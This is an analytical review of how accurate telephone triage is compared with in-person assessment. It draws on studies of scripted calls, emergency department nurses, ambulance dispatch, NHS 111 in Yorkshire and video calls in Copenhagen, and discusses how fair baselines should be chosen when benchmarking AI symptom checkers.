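Morreel, Philips and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of a new guideline for telephone triage in out-of-hours services*, tested a Belgian guideline before its introduction. On one day in April 2017, three GPs acted out ten cases for 12 operators at an ambulance dispatch centre. The operators had received brief training and knew the calls were a test.

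They rated urgency correctly in 35% of the 120 calls, too high in 39% and too low in 26%. For the most urgent cases, their specificity was 92% but their sensitivity was only 42%, which Morreel and colleagues describe as similar to the 46% in the review.

However, that 42% comes from only two cases, a man with severe abdominal pain and a baby with heat stroke and dehydration. The operators recognised the danger in 10 of 24 calls. Even if each call had presented a different case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 61%. With only two cases, replacing one could change the result greatly.

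Some of the apparent errors may also be due to the panel's labels. For a chemical burn on the forearm, none of the operators gave the panel's urgency level. All had opened the protocol for chemical exposure, while the panel had chosen the one for arm and leg problems. Morreel and colleagues accept that most of the protocols the operators wrongly chose were logical alternatives, and note that the same patient can get a different urgency level under the guideline depending on the protocol used.

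In another case, a man had chest pain and was hyperventilating. The panel judged that he needed no medical care at that moment, but only 9% of the operators agreed. An operator who hears about chest pain over the telephone has good reason to be more cautious than the people who wrote the case.

The number of urgency levels also affects the results. The Belgian guideline has six, which gives an operator more ways to be wrong than a scale with two or three. Morreel and colleagues compare their 35% with an earlier 93%, but in the earlier study GPs only had to decide whether care could wait.

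### Do simulated patients reveal danger or exaggerate it?

Huibers and colleagues suggest that studies of real patients are the most valid, because a few potentially complex scripts for simulated patients cannot represent everyone who calls. But they also see advantages in simulated patients, for whom researchers decide on the right answer before the call. An expert who reviews a real call afterwards may know that the patient recovered, and may then be too forgiving of a slow response.

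Simulated patients can also expose mistakes that the records don't show. In 11 of the 19 New Zealand calls about a sore throat, the nurse entered "no" for a history of rheumatic fever, although the script included one. In another two, the nurse wrote the illness in the comments but still entered "no" in the program. A reviewer who saw only the first 11 records would have had little reason to doubt the advice. A satisfaction survey would have missed the mistakes too, because the callers were generally happy.

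The method also helps because serious illness is rare among ordinary callers. The review's ten studies of such callers averaged fewer than 500 calls each. If 3% of callers were seriously ill, a study of that size would include about 15 of them, whereas Giesen and colleagues had 83 urgent calls among 352. They could also compare nurses on the same cases. Nurses trained on the guidelines had a tenth of the odds of underestimating an emergency, although the confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.81.

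A simulated call ends with the first decision, but Huibers and colleagues point out that many real patients contact a service again or see a doctor later, and that most illnesses do not worsen quickly. A decision rated unsafe in a test therefore would not necessarily harm a real patient, although in Yorkshire a second call often failed to correct the first.

A fairer test of the effect of harder cases keeps the services and the judges the same and changes only the patients. *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, by Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, came close to this with real Danish calls. Physicians who did not know the calls came from two groups found under-triage in 44 of 806 randomly chosen calls (5.5%) and 32 of 405 high-risk calls (7.9%).

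The difference is tiny compared with the fall from 97% to 46% in the review, but this study defined "high-risk" much more loosely, as anyone aged 30 or over with abdominal pain. Graversen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have let in many low-risk calls. They also left out the mildest of three grades of under-triage. The study is good evidence that triage does not fail half the time for a common, worrying symptom, but it cannot show how often triage fails in true emergencies.

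Studies with simulated patients have found real weaknesses, but their scores do not measure how common those weaknesses are, because the researchers choose which cases to write and how often to use each one. To estimate how often a service fails, they would have to weight each script by how often similar patients ring, and allow for what those patients would say without being asked. The 46% is an average over ten sets of difficult scripts, so it does not estimate the share of urgent callers whom telephone triage handles safely. The 89% may be too favourable, because experts often judged real calls with hindsight.

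### Which human score to use for an AI

Nguyen and colleagues advise developers of symptom checkers, programs that give triage advice to the public, to keep their error rates within the lower part of the range for telephone triage. They put under-triage in primary care at 10–19%. But the 10% comes from all patients who contacted a Belgian out-of-hours service. The 19% comes from Giesen and colleagues' scripted calls, almost a quarter of which were about actually or potentially life-threatening problems.

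A developer could make the same software look good or bad by choosing which of these figures to compare it with. Nguyen and colleagues cite a test in which symptom checkers missed 40% of emergency vignettes. That would look much worse than the 3% of ordinary callers whose triage was unsafe in the review, but better than the 54% of simulated patients. Neither comparison is fair, because the cases were different.

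Researchers should therefore compare an AI's score on hard vignettes only with human scores on equally hard cases. The surest way is to give the AI and human advisers the same cases, with the same facts at the start and the same further facts on request, and to mark both on one urgency scale against one answer key.

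## How much accuracy does the telephone cost compared with seeing the patient?

Nurses who examine patients in person also miss emergencies. NHS 111 missed about a quarter of the Yorkshire callers who became seriously ill, but using the telephone caused only the misses that a nurse in the same room would have avoided. Estimating their share requires knowing how accurate in-person triage is, and ideally comparing both kinds of triage on the same patients.

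### How accurate is triage in person?

The Manchester Triage System is among the most common in emergency departments. The nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's main complaint, such as chest pain, and checks for signs and symptoms that determine which of five urgency levels the patient is given. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* covers 288,663 patients at two hospitals in the Netherlands and one in Portugal.

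The researchers needed a standard for urgency that did not depend on the triage nurse, so they worked with a panel of specialists to define high urgency by what staff later measured and did. Patients counted as highly urgent if they had badly abnormal vital signs (such as pulse and breathing rate), responded only to pain or not at all, needed surgery within four hours, went to intensive or high care, or died in the department. The table shows the results for adults.

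| Hospital | Sensitivity for high urgency | Specificity | Sensitivity for death or intensive care | Placed at least one level too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC | 47% | 94% | 80% | 11.5% |
| Maasstad | 72% | 87% | 86% | 6.2% |
| Fernando Fonseca | 87% | 84% | 84% | 14.1% |

All the nurses had formal training in the same system, yet one hospital's nurses caught fewer than half of the highly urgent patients and another's caught seven in eight. Case mix explains part of the gap, because Erasmus MC receives many patients with rare or multiple illnesses. Record-keeping explains some of it too, because Fernando Fonseca had no data on high-care admissions or emergency surgery, so some patients its nurses missed may not have been counted as urgent. All three hospitals recorded deaths and intensive care similarly, and measured by those outcomes, their sensitivities were much closer.

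Fernando Fonseca could have both the highest sensitivity and the most under-triage because the last column also counts smaller errors, such as a patient who needed a hospital bed but was triaged as "standard".

Even these figures may overstate the nurses' accuracy. The nurses measured vital signs at their own discretion, and the researchers assumed that any missing measurement was normal. If a nurse wrongly judged a patient to be well and took no measurements, the error could be missing from the data.

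Other studies of in-person triage vary just as much. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 systems. Among adults who went to intensive care, triage had marked between 58% and 88% as highly urgent. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the results differed so much.

Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, calculated average accuracy for another widely used five-level system from 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Average sensitivity was about 82% both for death soon after triage and for admission to intensive care, which means in-person triage typically misses about one critically ill patient in five. Average specificity was 71% for death and 82% for intensive care. Sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% between studies, so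 the average is a poor prediction for any one hospital.

NHS 111 in Yorkshire had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 61% for deaths and organ support within three days of the call. The Emergency Severity Index had 82% and 71% for early deaths. Telephone triage therefore seems to have almost the same sensitivity and about ten points less specificity. This comparison is crude, because the NHS 111 callers had suspected Covid-19 while the Index was applied to patients with every kind of emergency, and the outcomes differed too.

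Even if telephone triage were as sensitive as emergency department triage, it might still be less safe. Wandl and colleagues point out that emergency departments do not send patients home based on triage alone. If a triage nurse underestimates how urgent a case is, the patient is still in the building and will eventually see a doctor, but after the same mistake an NHS 111 caller may be alone at home.

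### When doctors disagree about the same patient

Many comparisons of telephone and in-person triage use a doctor's opinion as the reference standard. Doctors disagree with each other, which limits the score any adviser can achieve.

*Is computer-assisted telephone triage safe?* (Meer, Gwerder and colleagues, 2012) compared how call-centre nurses, hospital doctors and primary care doctors judged the urgency of the same 153 walk-in patients at a Swiss university hospital. None of the patients had a life-threatening condition. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12 between the nurses and the hospital doctors and 0.16 between the nurses and the primary care doctors. It was only 0.38 even between the two groups of doctors.

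The kappa between doctors can be low even if they are good at their job. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are truly urgent, and a doctor examines them all, judging 90% of the urgent patients and 90% of the others correctly. The doctor then marks 180 patients as urgent, of whom only 90 are. Now suppose researchers use the doctor's judgments to score a perfectly accurate adviser.

| | Doctor marked urgent | Doctor marked not urgent | Total |
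|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect adviser marked urgent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Perfect adviser marked not urgent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The perfect adviser would appear to have a sensitivity of 50%, because the doctor called 180 patients urgent and the adviser agreed about only 90 of them. Kappa between them would be 0.59. A second doctor who was just as accurate and made mistakes independently would have a kappa of about 0.39 with the first, very close to the Swiss figure. The Swiss scale had more than two levels, so the match is partly luck, but the example shows that fairly accurate doctors can produce a kappa that low.

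The disagreement between doctors does not explain all of the Swiss result. The confidence intervals for kappa end at 0.19 and 0.24 in the two telephone comparisons, and the interval for the two groups of doctors starts at 0.28. The call-centre nurses therefore differed more from the doctors than the doctors differed from each other. The telephone could be the reason, but so could the nurses' training or their software. If the nurses were more cautious with every patient, kappa would fall even if they had lost no information by using the telephone.

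Few of the differences were dangerous. Meer and colleagues found that following the telephone advice could have put seven of the 153 patients (4.6%) in an avoidable hazardous situation. An expert panel reviewed the records and found a real risk to health or life in one case. This is only partly reassuring, because with so few patients the true rate of such risk could be as high as 3.6%, and the study did not include people with life-threatening conditions.

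### Two nurses, one patient

Comparing nurses with other nurses removes the difference in profession. In *Effect of Visual Cues, Vital Signs, and Protocols on Triage*, Salk, Schriger and colleagues (1998) had certified triage nurses interview each emergency department patient twice, once in person and once by telephone. In each interview, the nurse chose one of five urgency levels, then learned the patient's vital signs and chose again. In a second phase, the nurses also used written protocols for each complaint.

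The telephone nurse and the in-person nurse agreed on 43% to 49% of patients, depending on the comparison, with a kappa between 0.19 and 0.26. Neither vital signs nor protocols improved agreement or helped the nurses identify more of the patients who needed admission. Salk and colleagues concluded that telephone and in-person triage were not equivalent, and suggested that what a nurse sees may be important.

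But the experiment did not show how often two nurses would have agreed if both had seen the patient. *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* (2003) provides that comparison. In that study, 19 experienced triage nurses interviewed 201 patients in person, and each patient had two separate interviews. The nurses chose among five options, ranging from calling an ambulance to staying at home and seeing a doctor after more than 24 hours.

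The two nurses agreed on only 53% of patients, with a kappa of 0.30. After learning the vital signs, they agreed on 49%, with a kappa of 0.25. The researchers concluded that the telephone could explain only a small part of the poor agreement in the earlier study.

The loss in accuracy is between 4 and 10 percentage points if we use the 53%, and between 0 and 6 if we use the 49%. With 201 patients, chance adds further uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around the 53% runs from about 46% to 60%, so the true loss could be zero or somewhat above 10 points.

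A difference in agreement also understates the difference in accuracy, because the in-person nurse used for comparison is often wrong. Suppose that each patient has one correct urgency level, that nurses make mistakes independently, and that two nurses who are both wrong never pick the same wrong level. Two in-person nurses who agree 53% of the time must then each be right about 73% of the time, since 0.73 × 0.73 is about 0.53. A telephone nurse who agrees with one of them 43% to 49% of the time must be right about 59% to 67% of the time. The loss in accuracy would then be 6 to 14 points, compared with a 4 to 10 point drop in agreement. If nurses sometimes made the same mistake, the loss would be slightly larger.

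If we instead use the agreement measured after vital signs were known, the loss is between 0 and 8 points. That may be the less natural comparison, because the telephone nurses had also learned the vital signs, and a real telephone nurse usually cannot get them.

The 2003 study left out patients whom the delay of a second interview might have harmed, so it provides little evidence about the sickest people. In both studies, "in person" meant a short interview with a nurse. A doctor who takes a full history, listens to the chest and presses on the abdomen learns more, so the telephone would presumably compare less well with that kind of examination.

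### Walk-in patients who telephoned before seeing a doctor

*How accurate is telephone triage in out-of-hours care?* (2022), a Belgian study, compared telephone triage with a doctor's assessment in person. Researchers asked walk-in patients at two out-of-hours GP centres and three emergency departments to ring a triage number about their problem. An operator used a new guideline to choose an urgency level and a service. The patients did not learn the result and then saw a doctor as usual. The researchers treated the doctor's opinion as the right answer.

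The operators' advice was correct for 71% of patients, not urgent enough for 12% and too urgent for 17%. Because these were ordinary patients describing their own illnesses, the result is more relevant to real callers than the result from scripted calls, in which Belgian operators chose the right urgency only 35% of the time.

The study also found that operators recognised 82% of the patients whom a GP could manage. More worryingly, they recognised only 53% of the patients who, according to the doctor, needed more than a GP. The study gives lower figures for both settings, 36% at the GP centres and 48% at the emergency departments. These numbers cannot all come from the same calculation, because an overall figure cannot be higher than both of its parts. On any of them, operators would have directed about half of these patients or more to a GP.

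That does not necessarily mean that half of the serious cases could not be recognised by telephone. Nobody reported how often a second doctor would have agreed with the first, and in the invented example above, even a perfect adviser recognised only half of the patients whom the doctor called urgent. The 29% of patients on whom the operator and the doctor disagreed therefore include some whose condition could not be judged correctly by telephone, some for whom the operator or guideline was wrong, and some for whom the doctor was wrong.

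A German study of children, *Triage through telemedicine in paediatric emergency care* (Beyer, Moon and colleagues, 2022), shows how much disagreement remains when the remote adviser has almost all the information available in person. One paediatrician assessed each child in the emergency room, and another repeated the assessment from a different hospital. The second paediatrician had a video link and measurements of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level taken by a nurse or medical student with the child, so the study did not test telephone triage.

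The two paediatricians chose the same urgency level, out of four, for 154 of 227 children (68%). The remote paediatrician chose a lower level for 10% and a higher one for 22%. The on-site paediatrician placed 64 children in the two most urgent levels, and the remote one placed 50 of them there too, a sensitivity of 78% calculated from the published counts. The remote paediatrician placed 138 of the other 163 children (85%) in the two less urgent levels, as the on-site one had.

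Much of this disagreement cannot have come from the video link. The two assessments differed on heart rate for 27 children and on breathing rate for 22, although people at the bedside had measured both each time. The on-site assessment always came first, sometimes long before the remote one, and a frightened child's pulse can change in minutes. The paediatricians also disagreed about pain in 49 cases, with the remote one sometimes finding more and sometimes less. The remote paediatrician missed a sign that the on-site one had recorded, such as noisy breathing or a painful walk, in only a handful of cases. Children who arrived in a critical condition did not take part, so the study could not test whether the link would have hidden how ill they were.

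A self-triage app carries much less information than a video link. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compares an app based on the Manchester system with professional triage of the same 2,274 adults who had walked into an emergency department. The app chose the same urgency level as the professionals for 42.6% of patients, too high a level for 51.1% and too low a level for 6.3%. Its sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity 28.7%, so it caught nearly all the urgent patients but also marked most of the others as urgent. Some of the errors presumably arose because no professional saw or heard the patient, but the app's questions and thresholds could have caused the same pattern.

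Some studies include both telephone and in-person triage but cannot show how much accuracy is lost by telephone. *Validity of telephone and physical triage in emergency care* (van Ierland, van Veen and colleagues, 2011) covers nearly 10,000 Dutch patients triaged with the Netherlands Triage System, either by telephone at a GP centre or in person at an emergency department. In both settings, higher urgency levels generally went with signs of more serious illness. However, the two groups were made up of different patients, and the signs were hospital admission, treatment and follow-up for emergency department patients, but referral to hospital and advice to stay at home for callers. Referral and advice to stay at home are partly results of the triage itself.

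*Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*, a review of remote care, identified 14 studies of triage, but these often did not allow a direct comparison with in-person care.

### What ambulance crews found on arrival

Emergency calls provide much larger samples. A dispatcher judges urgency by telephone, and an ambulance crew sees the same patient soon afterwards. In three Nordic studies, comparing their assessments gave very different results.

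*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) compared dispatchers' telephone assessments with assessments on the scene for 6,416 ambulance missions around Tampere, Finland, in August 2021. The dispatchers identified urgent cases with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 71%. Of the patients they gave a low priority, 97% were also found not to be urgent on the scene, but only 29% of the high-priority missions turned out to be urgent.

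Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022), in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, found much worse agreement in Sweden. Across 22,345 calls that dispatchers handled without a nurse's help, the telephone priority matched the ambulance crew's assessment in 51%, was too low in 23% and too high in 26%. Sensitivity for the most urgent patients was 55%, and specificity was 67%.

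The Swedish and Finnish studies measured accuracy differently, so Swedish dispatchers may not have been that much worse than Finnish ones. In the Finnish study, the standard for judging a dispatcher's decision depended partly on the decision itself. For example, a patient who had died was classed as urgent if the ambulance had come with lights and siren, and as non-urgent if it had not. This makes dispatchers look more accurate than an independent standard would.

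The Swedish method had the opposite effect. The researchers left out 3,237 calls for which the crew had only reported the "same assessment as the dispatcher". That was probably necessary, since the crew had not entered a level of its own, but counting those calls as matches would raise overall agreement from 50% to about 56%.

The Norwegian results show that even people at the scene differ about the same patient. *Utilisation of a GP-staffed emergency response unit* (Rønning, Leonardsen and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,950 missions by a nurse and a GP who travel to emergencies together. On arrival, the nurse gave each patient one of five colours, from red (most urgent) to blue, without telling the doctor the result. Of the patients dispatchers had classed as "acute", the top telephone level, the nurse rated 31% orange and 34% yellow, the middle colour. Of those classed as "urgent", the next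 level down, the nurse rated nearly 19% orange or red.

The doctor's decisions did not always follow the nurse's colour ratings. Under local ambulance rules, patients rated red or orange go straight to hospital, but 16% of them stayed at home or went to a lower level of care. Patients with a lower rating would normally see a GP, but 31% went straight to hospital. The doctor, who had tests and ultrasound, may have been right each time, so a dispatcher who disagreed with the nurse could still have agreed with the doctor. Rønning and colleagues did not record what later happened to the patients, so we cannot tell who was right most often. The on-call doctor had also chosen which emergencies to attend, so these were not typical ambulance calls.

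A high-priority call for a stable patient is not always a mistake. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) object to researchers who treat several dispatch levels as one "urgent" group and call the mismatches over-triage. They maintain a commercial dispatch system, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection is reasonable. A dispatcher who cannot rule out a heart attack should send an ambulance quickly, even if the crew can later rule it out.

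The table lists the studies that reported how often two assessments of the same patient matched. The scales had different numbers of levels, and more levels make an exact match less likely.

| Study | Assessments compared | Same level | Remote level lower | Remote level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* | Two nurses, both in person | 49–53% | not applicable | not applicable |
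| Salk and colleagues | Nurse by telephone, nurse in person | 43–49% | not given | not given |
| *How accurate is telephone triage in out-of-hours care?* | Operator by telephone, treating doctor | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Torlén Wennlund and colleagues | Dispatcher by telephone, ambulance crew | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| Beyer and colleagues | Paediatrician by video with measurements, paediatrician on site | 68% | 10% | 22% |
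| *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* | App, professional in person | 43% | 6% | 51% |

Only the top two rows have a similar scale, staff and setting, and only the top row shows how much two people disagree when both can see the patient. The other rows do not show how much of the disagreement comes from the channel.

### NHS 111 and the ambulance crews in Yorkshire

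All of these studies compare one judgement with another. The best evidence comparing telephone and in-person assessment by what happened to patients again comes from Yorkshire. In *Prognostic accuracy of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Sutton and colleagues (2022) studied 7,549 adults whom ambulance crews had assessed between 26 March and 25 June 2020. The study had the same region and outcome as the study of NHS 111 callers, and nearly the same dates. Some patients were probably in both studies, since NHS 111 sent ambulances to almost 4,000 of its callers.

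The crews took 65% of the patients to hospital. If that decision counts as marking a patient urgent, their sensitivity was 84% and their specificity 39%. The researchers also calculated which decisions several scoring systems would have produced from the crews' first measurements. NEWS2, which UK hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients, uses vital signs. PRIEST, a score for suspected Covid-19, adds age, sex and how well the patient normally copes with daily activities. CRB-65, a pneumonia score, uses confusion, breathing rate, blood pressure and age.

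The sensitivity of NHS 111's telephone triage, at 74%, is 10 percentage points lower than the crews', but its specificity, at 62%, is 22 points higher. Comparing sensitivity alone would count the crews' greater caution as better judgement. It would be fairer to estimate how sensitive NHS 111 would have been if it had over-triaged as readily as the crews did.

The published counts allow an estimate. If every NHS 111 assessment except self-care had counted as urgent, sensitivity would have been 93% and specificity 33%. If the service had upgraded only a random share of its non-urgent assessments other than self-care, its results would have fallen on a straight line between its actual figures and that point. The last column of the table uses this method. For NEWS2, whose specificity was below 33%, the estimate also assumes that the service upgraded some self-care callers at random.

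| Decision or score for ambulance patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated NHS 111 sensitivity at that specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's decision to take the patient to hospital | 84% | 39% | 89% |
| NEWS2 of 2 or more | 96% | 30% | 94% |
| CRB-65 of 1 or more | 89% | 54% | 79% |
| PRIEST of 5 or more | 97% | 41% | 88% |

By this calculation, telephone triage did about 5 points better than crews who could see and measure the patient, 2 or 3 points worse than NEWS2, and 9 or 10 points worse than PRIEST and CRB-65. The first result mostly shows that these groups cannot simply be compared, since examining a patient could hardly make judgement worse.

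The most obvious reason is that the ambulance crews saw sicker patients. About 18% of their patients died or needed organ support, compared with 3% of the NHS 111 callers. Most people with a mild cough were never seen by an ambulance crew, so the crews had few easy cases to leave at home. Of the ambulance patients who survived without organ support, 21% had a low oxygen level or were already receiving oxygen. Those patients looked seriously ill, and it was sensible to take them to hospital, but each one lowered the crews' specificity.

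Sensitivity can also look better when more of the patients are very ill, because they are easier to recognise. Even so, 11% of the ambulance patients who died or needed organ support had a blood oxygen level above 95% without extra oxygen when the crew first measured it. Some had probably not yet become seriously ill.

The crews' decisions also depended on more than urgency. Some patients refused to go to hospital, and some were near the end of life and better off at home. If such a patient died, the study counted a miss, even if the crew had recognised how ill the patient was. Of the patients who stayed at home, 210 died or needed organ support. If the crews had recognised the danger in a third of those cases, their true sensitivity for serious illness would have been about 89%, the same as the telephone's at the same specificity. Nobody knows the real proportion. NHS 111's decisions also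 differed from the crews', because an urgent disposition could mean either a trip to hospital or an assessment within four hours.

Patients' wishes don't affect the scores, because the researchers calculated them for everyone. Marincowitz and colleagues warn that this may give the scores an unfair advantage over the crews. PRIEST would have marked 66% of patients for hospital, almost exactly the share that the crews took, with a sensitivity 13 points higher. The crews had the same measurements, so missing information about pulse or oxygen does not explain the difference.

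The lack of face-to-face contact also doesn't explain all of the 9- or 10-point gap between the telephone and the PRIEST and CRB-65 scores. Both scores include age, which any caller can state. NEWS2, which relies on what the crew measured and observed, did only slightly better than the telephone at the same specificity. PRIEST had almost the same sensitivity as NEWS2 but a specificity 11 points higher, and callers could have supplied the information that made the difference (age, sex and daily functioning). A remote service that asked for these facts and weighed them well might have closed part of the gap.

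Marincowitz and colleagues wrote that the telephone service they studied performed about as well as emergency department triage, and the comparison with the crews gives that claim some support. Their suggestion that no service could do better without measurements is harder to accept, because callers can report diabetes and earlier calls.

### A range for the loss

No study has measured the loss of accuracy directly, so any figure must come from comparisons that each have a serious flaw. The experiments with triage nurses suggest that the telephone reduces the share of patients placed at the right level by 0 to 14 percentage points. The Yorkshire scores suggest that sensitivity falls by 2 to 10 points at equal specificity, while the data on the Yorkshire crews suggest no loss. The averages for the Emergency Severity Index suggest that sensitivity falls little but specificity falls by about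 10 points.

A reasonable range for the accuracy lost by telephone is therefore 0 to about 15 percentage points, and 5 to 10 is the best working estimate. These figures apply to the share of patients judged correctly, or to sensitivity at an unchanged specificity. The two measures differ, but the comparisons are too rough to give each its own range.

The estimate is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Its upper end depends on two small experiments from 1998 and 2003 and on a simple assumption about how nurses make mistakes. The loss of accuracy could be larger if the telephone, rather than the difference between nurses and doctors, caused most of the disagreement in the Swiss study. Most of the paired studies also excluded the patients most obviously in danger. The range is an average over many complaints, and the loss could be far greater for an illness that is easy to see but hard to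 describe.

The evidence better supports the conclusion that the telephone causes only a minority of the missed cases. If using the telephone lowered sensitivity by 5 to 10 percentage points, triage in person would have caught about 60 to 120 of the 310 seriously ill callers whom NHS 111 missed in Yorkshire.

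## What is lost without measurements, sight or voice?

The loss of 5 to 10 percentage points is an estimate for telephone advice. A text-only adviser also loses the information in a person's voice. Each kind of missing information matters most for different illnesses, and some of it can be supplied in other ways. For example, a parent can type in a thermometer reading.

### How much the history reveals

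Doctors have long taught that most diagnoses come from the history, which is the patient's account of the illness in answer to a doctor's questions. Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) tested this in *Relative contributions of history-taking, physical examination, and laboratory investigation*. Physicians recorded a diagnosis for each of 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after the examination. For 66 patients (83%), the diagnosis after the history agreed with the one finally accepted. The examination was useful for seven patients and laboratory tests for another seven.

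Peterson, Holbrook and colleagues (1992) found much the same in *Contributions of the history, physical examination, and laboratory investigation in making medical diagnoses*. The history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of their 80 outpatients (76%), the examination in 10 and tests in 9.

Neither percentage measures how well an adviser could triage from typed answers. The doctors in both studies took the history face to face, so they saw the patient walk in, breathe and speak before the examination began. The patients were also well enough to wait for an outpatient appointment, unlike most people having a heart attack.

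The percentage of patients diagnosed correctly also gives every patient equal weight. Suppose that 1,000 people contact a service, that 50 of them need urgent care, and that the history alone gives the right diagnosis for 825, or 83%. The other 175 could include none of the urgent patients or all 50, so the 83% does not measure how many emergencies the service would recognise from the history.

Triage can also succeed when diagnosis fails. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of programs that take typed symptoms and suggest diagnoses or a level of care. Depending on the study, the programs on average listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases but gave the correct triage advice in 49% to 90%. The two ranges come from partly different studies, so the gap is approximate.

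### Pulse, breathing rate and oxygen

Emergency departments take measurements early in triage. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes the Emergency Severity Index as a series of four questions. Nurses answer the first two from the main complaint and the first vital signs, before they ask about the patient's history or other symptoms. A remote adviser has to begin with the main complaint but no vital signs.

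The sickest patients may be the hardest to recognise without seeing them or taking measurements. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two language-model tools on written information about 10,030 emergency visits, without vital signs, and compared their answers with the Index levels in the hospital's records. The nurses who triaged those patients had seen them and taken measurements. The better tool underestimated the urgency for 13% of all patients, but for 67% of those in level 1, who need immediate life-saving treatment.

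Missing measurements could explain that pattern, but so could a model bias against assigning the top level. The better tool put nearly all the misplaced level 1 patients in level 2, which is still an emergency. For someone at home, the error would matter only if it changed the advice from calling an ambulance to going to hospital by car.

Other evidence suggests that vital signs add less on average. In Salk and colleagues' experiment, vital signs did not improve agreement between the nurses. In Yorkshire, the vital-signs score NEWS2 was only slightly more sensitive than NHS 111 at the same specificity. The PRIEST score did better, partly because it used facts that a patient could type.

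Measurements can help a few patients a great deal even if the average gain is small. A measurement changes the triage decision only when it contradicts the patient's account, as when someone who feels slightly short of breath has a dangerously low oxygen level. Normal readings can also be falsely reassuring, since some of the Yorkshire ambulance patients who later died or needed organ support had good oxygen levels at first.

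Telephone and text services lack the same measurements, and both can recover some of them. A patient who owns a thermometer, a blood pressure monitor or an oxygen sensor can type the readings as easily as say them. The main difficulty is that most callers do not own all of these devices, or may use them badly. The estimate of what is lost by telephone already includes the effect of missing vital signs, so adding it again for text would count it twice.

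### Video against telephone in Copenhagen

A video call adds sight to a telephone call and changes little else. Copenhagen's Medical Helpline 1813, which handles about a million calls a year, tried video calls for young children in two studies. Nurses texted the parent a link, and the parent used a smartphone to show the child live.

*Video triage of children with respiratory symptoms at a medical helpline* (Gren, Hasselager and colleagues, 2023) included children aged six months to five years with a cough, a cold or difficulty breathing. Nurses used video on one working day and the telephone on the next, and later switched between the two from call to call. For *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever* (2023), the same researchers asked nurses to alternate between video and telephone for calls about feverish children aged three months to five years.

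| | Respiratory symptoms: video | Respiratory symptoms: telephone | Fever: video | Fever: telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 336 | 281 | 371 | 383 |
| Advised to stay at home | 63% | 58% | 53% | 56% |
| Seen at a hospital within 8 hours | 39% | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| Seen at a hospital within 48 hours | 46% | 51% | 52% | 49% |
| Stayed in hospital at least 12 hours | 13 (3.9%) | 7 (2.5%) | 16 (4.3%) | 7 (1.8%) |

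The researchers had hoped that video would raise the share of children who could stay at home by 10 percentage points. Among children with respiratory symptoms, the share was 5 points higher with video (p = 0.19), and among those with fever it was about 3 points lower. No child in either study died, suffered lasting injury or went to intensive care.

Video may still help, because these studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that they needed 774 children for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. The respiratory study stopped at 617 when the pandemic overwhelmed the helpline, and the fever study analysed 754. The 95% confidence interval for video's effect on the share of children who stayed at home, calculated from the published counts, runs from a 2-point decrease to a 13-point increase for respiratory symptoms, and from a 10-point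 decrease to a 5-point increase for fever. A study would need about 3,000 children to detect a 5-point gain reliably.

The studies were far too small to show whether video prevents dangerous mistakes. About 3% of the children with respiratory symptoms spent at least 12 hours in hospital. If telephone nurses wrongly advised a quarter of these children to stay at home, and video halved this error, the number missed would fall from seven or eight per 1,000 calls to about four. A study would need roughly 6,200 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. No serious harm occurred among 617 children, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

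The main outcome, the share of children staying at home, was also a poor measure of accuracy. If seeing the child led nurses to send ten more sick children to hospital and keep ten more well ones at home, triage would improve but that share would not change. Later hospital visits offer a partial check. In the respiratory study, hospitals saw more children within 48 hours than nurses had originally referred, 32 more in the video group and 25 more in the telephone group. Each figure is about 15% of the children in that group whom nurses had advised to stay at home, so the two groups apparently had similar rates of later referral.

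In the fever study, nurses sent similar numbers of children to hospital with and without video, but 55 children in the video group received hospital treatment within eight hours, compared with 29 in the telephone group. If the groups had been alike at the start, this would be good evidence that seeing the children helps nurses choose the right ones to send.

The video and telephone groups differed because nurses sometimes chose video for children with severe or complicated symptoms. Parents in the video group remembered being more worried before the call, with a median of 4 on a five-point scale compared with 3 in the telephone group. Nine video calls concerned fever with a rash, compared with one telephone call. These differences make the comparison unreliable, but they also suggest when experienced nurses think it is most useful to see the child.

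Doctors rely on sight for more than rashes. Gren and colleagues point out that doctors use whether a feverish infant looks well to decide how much testing and treatment the child needs. A parent can answer questions about feeding, drowsiness and skin colour, but may never have seen a seriously ill baby for comparison. The respiratory study left out infants under six months, who are at higher risk and harder to assess, so it did not test video on the children it might help most.

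### What a voice carries and what typing adds

Speech carries information that callers do not choose to give. A nurse can hear someone stop for breath in the middle of a sentence, slur a word or cry out in pain. A long pause before an easy answer may be a sign of confusion. Gren and colleagues cite several studies in which tone of voice, breathing and pauses were crucial to handling calls. In a typed exchange, a long pause might mean that the patient is confused or just that they were interrupted.

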